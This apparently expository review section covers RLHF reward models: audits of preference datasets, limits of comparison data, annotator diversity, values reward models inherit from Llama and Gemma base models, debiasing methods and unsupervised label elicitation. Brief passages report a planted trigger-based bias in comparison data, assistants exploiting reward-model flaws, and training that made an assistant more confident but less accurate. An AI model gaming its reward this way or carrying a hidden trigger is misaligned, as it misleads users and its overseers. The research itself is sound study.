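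*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured what HH-RLHF added to a reward model by comparing the model before and after training on it. GPT-4 marked each text in the 160,800 pairs for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points of reward each feature was worth. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparisons by judges asked to look for harm can therefore make harmlessness count for more than style, at least in a dataset with enough harmful answers to reject.

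The later reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. On the pairs where both versions disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 agreed with it only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noisy labels, but the reward model and GPT-4 might also share a standard of helpfulness that the annotators didn't use.

These audits cover public datasets, and Bhatia and colleagues also used standard public data when they found that chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stances. The comparisons behind leading commercial assistants may balance style and values differently. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

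### Tracing a reward model to single comparisons

Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating the effect of one training example. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used them to estimate how a reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. The calculation starts with that comparison's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on it would move the network's weights. It then uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how far the weights would move, since the other comparisons limit the change. The last step is to calculate whether this movement would raise or lower the loss on the trusted set. Computing the exact curvature for a language model takes far too much computation, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed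 each comparison's gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000.

To test influence scores, researchers reversed some HH-RLHF labels to favour longer answers, changing 6.56% of 15,000 labels. The scores detected the changed labels with an accuracy of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. Their accuracy was somewhat lower, at 0.711, on labels altered to favour flattery or agreement with the user.

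The researchers then applied the method to the original dataset, using trusted comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Excluding ties, the random sample had an error rate of 16%. This matches the estimate from independent errors, but the sample is too small for the match to be strong evidence.

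The choice of trusted set determines which comparisons look harmful. A developer who trusted long answers would get a different list. The method also examines only the reward model, so it doesn't show which comparisons produced a particular habit in the finished assistant.

### Order without size

Even a complete set of correct labels would not show how much better one answer is than another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, proved that lacking this information can lead to a much worse model. The table below adds numbers to one of their examples, in which a model must use the same strategy for three questions because it can't tell them apart. Each entry is the true value of an answer.

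| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Check the work first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Ask for clarification | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking the work has the highest total value but never comes first, and direct answers beat it on two questions out of three. Standard RLHF works like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its rank, so here it selects direct answers. A better algorithm couldn't solve the problem, because every comparison would come out the same if checking were worth 0.1 on every question instead of 0.9, and in that case direct answers would be best.

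Their theorem generalises the example. It treats post-training as choosing which of the model's existing capabilities to apply to each question, and assumes there are far more possible questions than the model can distinguish. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the one the algorithm produces, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. The factor between them grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the gap is this large for a typical objective.

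Noise in people's choices can help, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a more lopsided split indicates a larger difference in reward. Zhao and colleagues argue that this works only if choice frequencies follow a known rule linking them to value. They proved that a similar problem remains under a different rule, in which an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its value. The evidence on disagreement supports their caution, since a 73% split can mean a mild preference that everyone shares or a strong one that 27% of people oppose.

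They also tested whether comparisons discourage careful reasoning. For 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one of which backtracked to reconsider its steps. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of the pairs. An AI judge may not share people's tastes, but the result fits the example. When both answers are correct, the one that checks its steps loses the comparison, even if checking would prevent errors on other questions.

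A few judgments of how much better or worse one answer is than another would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of these judgments it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of capabilities. Judges could provide them by flagging especially bad answers. Without such data, the sizes of a reward model's scores depend partly on the formula that developers fit and on how the network generalises.

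### Whose judgments the labels record

HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons came from 115 annotators. PRISM recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and linked each rating to the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of its 21 models changed with who was judging. Counting only participants in the United States moved one model down four places, and counting only those in Africa moved another up seven. Some of this variation is chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Some models also did well on controversial subjects but poorly in ordinary conversation.

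The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group included only men from the US sample, the model it chose tended to be worse for everyone else. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice less than half the time when it was shown with three others.

Recruiting more varied judges doesn't help if the answers they compare don't differ in ways they care about. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious or secular responses to a request for advice. Their preferences varied widely within each country. When replying in English, the 21 language models in the study almost always gave secular answers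 that emphasised individual autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one with traditional values.

To isolate the effect of the answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced human judges with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closer to a given value. When they trained Llama models on its choices between ordinary sampled answers, the trained models barely differed from the originals. They then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and repeated the training. This time, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This method worked much better than sampling answers independently from 21 different models.

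Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Movva and colleagues' audit shows that the technique changed how the answers differed. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about their values, but PRISM's answers differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. At least 10 people judged the answers to each of 2,582 Community Alignment prompts, so researchers can also see where individuals disagree. They disagreed most about layout. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, while the majority strongly prefers lists.

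## What does the reward model take from the model it is built on?

A reward model can score responses that annotators never compared. Annotators probably never had to choose between "Love" and "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever, for example, but a reward model gives both words a score. That score depends on how the network generalises. Because the network begins as a language model, training on comparisons adjusts representations it already has.

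### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, code and emoji. These vocabularies are small enough to score in full, so the search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

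They applied it to ten public reward models that ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The "Love" and "Freedom" models, which one developer trained on the same preference data, are the two smallest, with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

The Gemma-based model gave "Love" 4.28 and "Freedom" at most 3.86, while the Llama-based model gave "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model predicts that people would choose "Love" at least 60% of the time, and the second that they would choose "Freedom" 64% of the time. The models rank the words in opposite order, but neither predicts a strong preference. Capitalization also matters about as much as the choice of word. The Llama-based model gave "LOVE" 3.25, almost the same as "Freedom".

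The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues saw the first pattern as a trace of training for harmlessness and the second as a trace of training for helpfulness. But if both models learned from the same preference data, the data alone can't explain the difference. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because such words appear mostly in unsafe, rejected answers. The preference data is a more plausible source of this shared bias than of the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom".

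To see whether the pattern held beyond one pair, the researchers measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens the vocabularies share. Whether two models had the same base explained about 27% of the variance in these similarities. However, models with different bases also differed in other ways. The Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 31st on the leaderboard, and the Llama-based ones between 10th and 20th. The top three were also much larger than the rest, at 27 billion parameters. When the regression included closeness on the leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base model only 0.05, which was at best marginally significant. Ten public models are too few to separate the effect of the base from the effects of everything that varies with it.

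Reward models may also inherit a preference for common words. For the prompt about the "worst thing ever", more frequent English words scored higher in seven of the ten models, and in eight after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. A common word isn't an especially good answer to that question. Christian and colleagues suspect the preference comes from the base model, which learned in pretraining to give common words high probability. If so, RLHF may favour common words twice, since they start out more probable in the assistant and then also earn more reward.

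Comparing base models can't reveal anything that all of them share. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 visitors voted on which of two items they ranked higher, from thousands taken from Wikipedia. The ten reward models' rankings of these items correlated on average at 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. The visitors put "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average, and five of the ten put "Unconditional love" at the top. The visitors were self-selected and saw pictures, which may explain part of the gap between their ranking and the models'. The models may agree with one another because they learned from similar comparisons, or because their base models learned from similar text. In the second case, replacing Gemma with Llama would not reveal that the shared preferences came from pretraining.

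### Agency and communion

For their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues replaced the single prompt with 54 variations, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of reading the top-scoring words informally. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship").

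On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words, such as "family", higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal would not occur if the models simply gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. For two bell-shaped distributions that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Llama-based models also favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. Both families favour communion among their ten top-scoring tokens, Gemma more strongly. On average, those ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model, compared with 5 and 0 for a Gemma-based model.

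A second set of lists covered five moral themes, and the results were less clear. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect which words a model scores highly in general more than what it treats as good.

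### The same split in the underlying models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues tested this on the smallest Gemma 2 model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by comparing the probabilities each gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative prompts. The difference appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the versions that had only been pretrained.

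They then compared models using the implicit reward from DPO, which can be calculated for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, one can calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama and run an exhaustive token search on it.

The raw ratio gives misleading results for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a piece of junk has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.2, far above the 1.6 of a word that rises from 10% to 50%. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's, the score is

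½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The word now scores 0.48 and the junk about 0.00000005. To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition", then compared the fine-tuned model with the original. The measure was one of the two that best recovered the ten words when the prompt format differed from the training format.

For the two small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest score, which makes it the token most characteristic of Llama. The token most characteristic of Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which begins bold text, and the second was "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairs of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairs aren't independent,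 because they come from only ten models in two families, but they do show that the difference isn't limited to small models like those in the team's training experiments.

### How many comparisons it takes to close the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways at once, so Christian and colleagues trained their own in pairs. They built each pair on the same two small instruction-tuned models, using identical settings and data for both. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, a developer of reward models. The others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

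In the Skywork run, the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Training on the comparisons then narrowed it. In the Gemma-based model, scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while in the Llama-based model they rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". About a third of the way through training, the rankings of the two kinds of words stabilised, but a gap remained between them.

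The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but the amount of data mattered. The researchers estimate that reducing the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The number needed seems to depend on the base model. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen- and Llama-based models didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and the Qwen-based model still differed from the other two even after about 100,000 comparisons.

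The most striking case is a pair of public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, that still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers had also added a term to the training loss to preserve the network's ability to generate text, and this may well preserve the base model's preferences too. The original "Love" and "Freedom" models belong to the same family, so the best-known example of inheritance may show a stronger effect than an ordinary reward model would.

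### Is pretraining the source?

Even in the controlled runs, different companies had already instruction-tuned the Llama and Gemma starting models, so the difference between the reward models could have come from that stage rather than pretraining. Christian and colleagues respond that the purely pretrained versions show the same split. This makes pretraining the likelier origin, though it doesn't show how much instruction tuning added. They could have tested this directly by training reward models from the pretrained versions.

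The training method may also have preserved the base models' preferences. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Updating every weight might have closed the gap with fewer comparisons, but the paper doesn't report such a run. Other developers trained the ten public reward models with their own methods, and those models show the same split, which is some evidence against this explanation.

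A further objection is that assistants rarely answer in one word. The authors reply that the result held across 54 prompts and that their 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers. In that study, they used an optimisation algorithm to search for high-scoring token sequences, and found answers such as "LIFE" and "LOVE" decorated with asterisks. But they ran the searches for two- and three-token answers only on the small Gemma-based model. These searches show that its preferences extend slightly beyond single tokens. They don't show whether Llama- and Gemma-based models would score a paragraph of advice differently.

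An older experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), isolates pretraining much better. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained Google's T5 model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from a single corpus. They then turned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

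The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For judging summaries, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. They disagreed much more when they picked the best of 16 new answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, so part of the disagreement came from pretraining. Human comparisons determined how the models ranked answers like those in the dataset, but random variation in pretraining influenced how they ranked other answers.

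The seed experiment is strong evidence that reward models inherit something from pretraining, but the differences that seeds produce are arbitrary. Christian and colleagues point out that the difference they found is systematic, since it recurs across versions and sizes of the same model family. The seed experiment establishes that differences in pretraining cause differences in reward models, and the Llama and Gemma experiments suggest that these can include differences in values.

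Reward models may also take political leanings from the model they are built on. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matched topics. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. To see whether subjective human preferences were responsible, they trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of facts and three sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still leaned left, usually more so for larger models.

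The datasets contained very little politics, and the team removed what they found. They also trained a simple model that counts short word sequences, to test whether wording common to false and right-leaning statements could explain the slant. Such wording could explain it in one of the four datasets, the one generated by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not in the others. The slant varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate and labour unions, and right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation.

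Fulay and colleagues didn't determine where the slant comes from, but suggested that associations from pretraining might contribute. That would explain how training on facts about science could affect scores for statements about unions. But they didn't repeat the experiment with a different family of pretrained models, so the slant could also come from undetected patterns in the fact datasets or in the statements GPT-3.5 wrote. More recent results don't fit a single political direction. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer stereotypes about gender and occupation.

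### Removing biases from a reward model

Most methods for removing biases target length, flattery or formatting. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to do this by changing the comparisons. Its procedure identifies superficial features that a reward model responds to, adds them to rejected answers, and retrains the reward model to still score the better answers higher. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, changed the training loss instead. They trained a second network to predict an unwanted attribute, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal representations, and penalised the reward model for carrying information about that attribute. They attribute such biases to the preference data, so their method isn't aimed at values from pretraining.

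Other researchers edit a finished reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used answers that differed only in one feature, such as whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure". They averaged the model's internal representations of the answers with and without that phrase, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. Removing that direction from each answer's representation reduced the bias. The same technique worked for length and for an answer's position in a list, but it didn't work well for sycophancy or for a tendency to reward the writing styles of particular language models. These last two biases seem to involve more than one direction.

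Biases towards format and length may be easier to remove because reward models represent them in simple ways. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, reduced several biases by suppressing fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons, mainly in early layers. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that formatting features are also concentrated in early layers and transfer between models. Suppressing these features raised accuracy on a benchmark's hardest comparisons by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Both methods require researchers to choose a bias in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to learn which attributes influence a reward model and then select the relevant ones for each new dataset.

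These experiments concern biases with a fairly clear standard of correctness. For example, extra words shouldn't make a correct answer to a sum lose to a wrong one. There is no such standard for how much a reward model should value freedom relative to love. Before removing an inherited value, a developer has to decide what should replace it, and the other base model's preference is no more neutral.

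*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require naming the bias. It compresses the reward model's representation of the input, keeping information that helps predict people's choices and discarding as much else as possible. In principle, this could discard inherited distinctions that the comparisons don't support, but it would keep an inherited preference that happens to predict people's choices. The paper's tests concern assistants that exploit flaws in the reward model, so the method's effect on values like agency is unknown.

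Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models. Combining models with different pretraining seeds worked better than combining models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, as one would expect if part of the error comes from pretraining. Combining scores didn't correct errors that all five models shared. In one example, every model gave a high score to a wordy answer that didn't address the question. Similarly, combining scores from Llama- and Gemma-based reward models might cancel some of their differences but would leave whatever both families learned from similar text.

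A reward model that looks less biased can still train a worse assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. According to the researchers, length and confidence both earn reward, so when length is penalized, training relies more on confidence to increase the reward.

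They proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish this outcome from a real improvement, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer in the set. Training moves the assistant towards answers outside the set, and the new bias appears in those. They surveyed 30 published works on removing biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule this out.

### From the reward model to the assistant

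Christian and colleagues expect assistants to acquire the values that reward models inherit, and say training would favour the words each reward model ranks highest. But they didn't train any assistant with the reward models they studied, so their evidence is also limited to scores and doesn't show how an assistant would behave.

The formula for the optimum shows how large the effect could be. The reward for "Love" minus the reward for "Freedom" is at least 1.02 points higher in the Gemma-based reward model than in the Llama-based one. If a developer trained the same starting model to the optimum against each of them, the odds of "Love" against "Freedom" would be at least 2.8 times as high with the Gemma-based reward model at β = 1, and at least 160 times as high at β = 0.2. Real training may stop well before this optimum.

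There is direct evidence that pretraining seeds cause differences between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO to train assistants to summarise text and ranked the summaries with their reward models. As training went on, the reward models' rankings diverged, especially when their pretraining seeds differed and the KL penalty was weak. The assistant had become tuned to the particular reward model that trained it. Chance variation in a reward model's pretraining can therefore change what an assistant writes, even though the assistant never went through that pretraining run.

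It is less certain how much of a specific bias passes from the reward model to the assistant. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a bias in comparison data so that a reward model favoured a certain kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained assistant, or 17% to 23% as much. The paper attributes the loss to the KL penalty, so the percentage would probably change with β and the length of training. This bias also came from the comparisons, and one inherited from the base model could behave differently. For example, if the assistant and the reward model share a base model, the assistant already leans the same way before reinforcement learning starts.

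Murthy and colleagues varied the assistant's base model but used the same reward model for all their PPO runs. None of these studies ran the reverse experiment, which would be to train one starting model against a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model fitted to the same comparisons, then test whether the two assistants weigh agency and communion differently in ordinary answers. It is reasonable to expect reward models to pass their inherited values on to assistants, but these studies haven't demonstrated it.

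## How much preference information does the pretrained model already hold?

Researchers can test what human comparisons contribute by leaving them out, and early attempts showed that a language model can still be useful without them. In 2021, Anthropic researchers turned pretrained models into general assistants with only a carefully written prompt, and from 2022 developers began to replace human judges with AI ones. Neither approach isolates what pretraining provides, because people write the prompts and the AI judges have usually had post-training.

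### Labels without human judges

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pretrained models to label comparisons without any human labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with pairs of responses and a claim about each pair, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". It then searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together according to the pretrained model.

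The search begins by labelling a few examples, typically eight, at random. At each step it picks an example, shows the model the others with their current labels, and adopts the label the model finds most probable. It repairs contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A, and checks whether the whole set now has a higher score:

score = w × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

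Here w is a weight that the researchers choose. The search keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from bad early labels, but it keeps fewer of these as it goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with claims about harmlessness. If honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model will predict that writing correct code is also labelled more harmless than cheating on the tests for it. The opposite labels would also be free of contradictions, but the model assigns them a lower probability because it learned from text what people mean by "harmless".

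On Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions with paired answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ICM labels agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time. The same model reached 65.5% when trained on human labels and 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's. When asked which answer was better, the pretrained model did about as well as guessing. It therefore had information about people's preferences that a direct question didn't bring out. However, each human training label was one crowdworker's judgment, so ICM was compared with fairly noisy supervision.

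The team then tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to those labels and trained an assistant against it with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model fitted to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average, the two assistants' answers scored about equally well. The assistant trained with ICM labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

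With 5,000 comparisons each, the human-supervised reward model scored somewhat higher on RewardBench than the unsupervised one, which averaged 79%. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, where most reward models scored close to chance and the human-supervised one reached 66%. With only 512 human labels, however, the human-supervised model did worse than the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels.

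People still influenced the unsupervised assistant in two ways. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, and it had presumably learned from human judgments. The researchers also named the quality they wanted, with the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". That sentence takes 480 bits to store as plain text, while 5,000 human labels carry about 1,800 bits at the 0.36 bit per label estimated from contractors' agreement. A short description can replace most of those labels because the pretrained model already connects words like "helpful" with certain kinds of answer.

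The method fails when the model wouldn't guess the preference. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it was no more accurate than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that helps explain this, in which the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description, given the pretrained model. A preference for poems that mention the sun is easy to describe once someone has suggested it, but nothing in the task distinguishes it from thousands of other preferences.

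Human comparisons are therefore hardest to replace when they record an unusual preference or when groups of people disagree. HH-RLHF's annotators, unlike LMArena's visitors, mostly favoured refusing violent requests, and a developer can't use consistency alone to decide which group to follow.

Naming the right quality in the prompt isn't always enough either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, on comments from a fact-checking website. The prompt asked whether each comment was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the comments' political leaning better than their truth. In another test, which mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, the methods were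 about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. A developer who uses such a method to label answers about politics could get consistent, confident labels that record something other than the quality named in the prompt.

### Reading a reward from next-token probabilities

Wen and colleagues still had to fit a reward model. In *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues argue that this step is unnecessary because a network that predicts text already contains a reward function. Their derivation uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their actions.

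Suppose that whoever wrote the training text chose each token according to its value, Q, which counts the token's own reward and the rewards that could follow it. The writer usually picks high-value tokens but sometimes picks others:

P(token) = e^(Q(token)) / Σ e^(Q(any token))

A language model uses the same formula to turn its raw scores for tokens, called logits, into probabilities. (Li and colleagues include a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Pretraining adjusts the logits to make the training text as probable as possible. One standard form of inverse reinforcement learning fits Q by the same criterion, so the logits are a valid solution for Q.

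To recover the reward for a single token, subtract the value of the position it leads to. The value of a position, V, is the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, so log P(token) equals Q(token) − V(current position). This gives:

r(token) = log P(token) + V(current position) − V(next position)

When the rewards for a whole answer are added up, each position's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first remains:

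r(answer) = log P(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so for comparing answers, the reward inside a language model is the logarithm of the answer's probability. This reward requires only one model, whereas the implicit reward in DPO compares the probabilities of two. For the model that answers coffee 90% of the time, the reward for coffee is 2.2 higher than the reward for tea.

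If a developer trains that model on its own reward with β = 1, the formula for the optimum makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square of its original probability. Coffee therefore rises from 90% to about 99%. This kind of training can strengthen a preference but never reverse it. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reinforce its own biases this way.

The derivation also assumes that the people who wrote the text are experts pursuing the reward that the developer wants to recover. But people write online to help, to sell, to show off and to hurt, and common kinds of answer get a high reward whatever their purpose. In a context that resembles a hostile comment thread, an insult could well get a higher reward than an apology.

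Li and colleagues prove that their reward predicts comparisons well if the model's probabilities are close to the expert's. The guarantee is loose for long answers, because the error bound is half the number of tokens times the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 200-token answer, the bound is informative only if every log-probability is within 0.01 of the expert's.

The reward scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, a test of how accurately reward models pick the better of two answers, compared with 70.1% for the best conventional reward model tested. But the researchers extracted it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. The result therefore shows that a post-trained model can judge answers without a separate reward model, but not how much of that ability came from pretraining.

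The reward also depended heavily on the prompt, so the same weights contain many reward functions. On comparisons from academic users, the reward was right 77% of the time when the prompt described academic preferences and 32% of the time when the prompt described preferences in literature and art.

### Knowing a preference and having one

To predict text well, a base model has to match the tone of what it continues, whether that is a kind letter or a cruel thread. It can therefore predict what people prefer without being disposed to act on those preferences. Researchers can elicit this knowledge by asking the right question or searching for consistent labels, but the model's disposition shows in what it does without instructions about whose preferences to follow.

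Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey questions as particular groups would answer them. One pretrained Llama model produced separate sets of answers for Democrats, Republicans and various countries. The researchers then put each group's answers into a chat model's prompt as examples and asked the chat model to predict that group's majority answer to new questions.

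| Survey | With ICM's answers as examples | With the group's real answers as examples |
|---|---|---|
| US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |

The same network predicted both parties' opinions, so its success can't mean that it holds them. Its knowledge was also uneven. ICM's examples did not significantly improve predictions for political independents, Nigeria or Russia over a prompt that only described the group, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains too little about some populations.

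Moral judgments follow a similar pattern. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on four pretrained models and compared the labels with crowdworkers' verdicts on everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The labels matched at least 81% of the verdicts for every model, about as well as models trained on human labels. When prompted directly, the smallest Llama model barely beat chance. The models were worst at judging which of two situations was more pleasant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 82% on those questions, compared with about 94% on questions of duty and justice.

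Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as evidence of latent moral reasoning. It shows that pretrained models can recognise what most crowdworkers would approve of. But a model could match every crowdworker verdict and still recommend something they disapprove of, such as quitting a job without notice.

The distinction also applies to Wen and colleagues' unsupervised reward model, which shows that Claude's pretrained network contained information about which answers people would find helpful. The assistant became disposed to give such answers only when reinforcement learning rewarded them. Wen and colleagues used no human labels, but they still used reinforcement learning.

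Post-trained assistants can also switch between different ways of weighing honesty against kindness. Murthy and colleagues told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI either to be informative or to make the listener feel good, then estimated the values behind their answers. The estimates shifted in the expected directions, and by more than they did for people given similar instructions. Without such instructions, the models used a default weighting.

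### How much must post-training add?

If pretraining already captures what people prefer, post-training may need to add very little. In a 2023 paper, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. They supported it by turning a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 example answers. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training.

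Part of the dispute is about what counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring superficiality in bits, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model's weights, which don't count toward its length. It might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, but any program that reaches the score puts an upper limit on it.

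Some of these limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%. Without help, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. The best results on instruction following required much larger programs, of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

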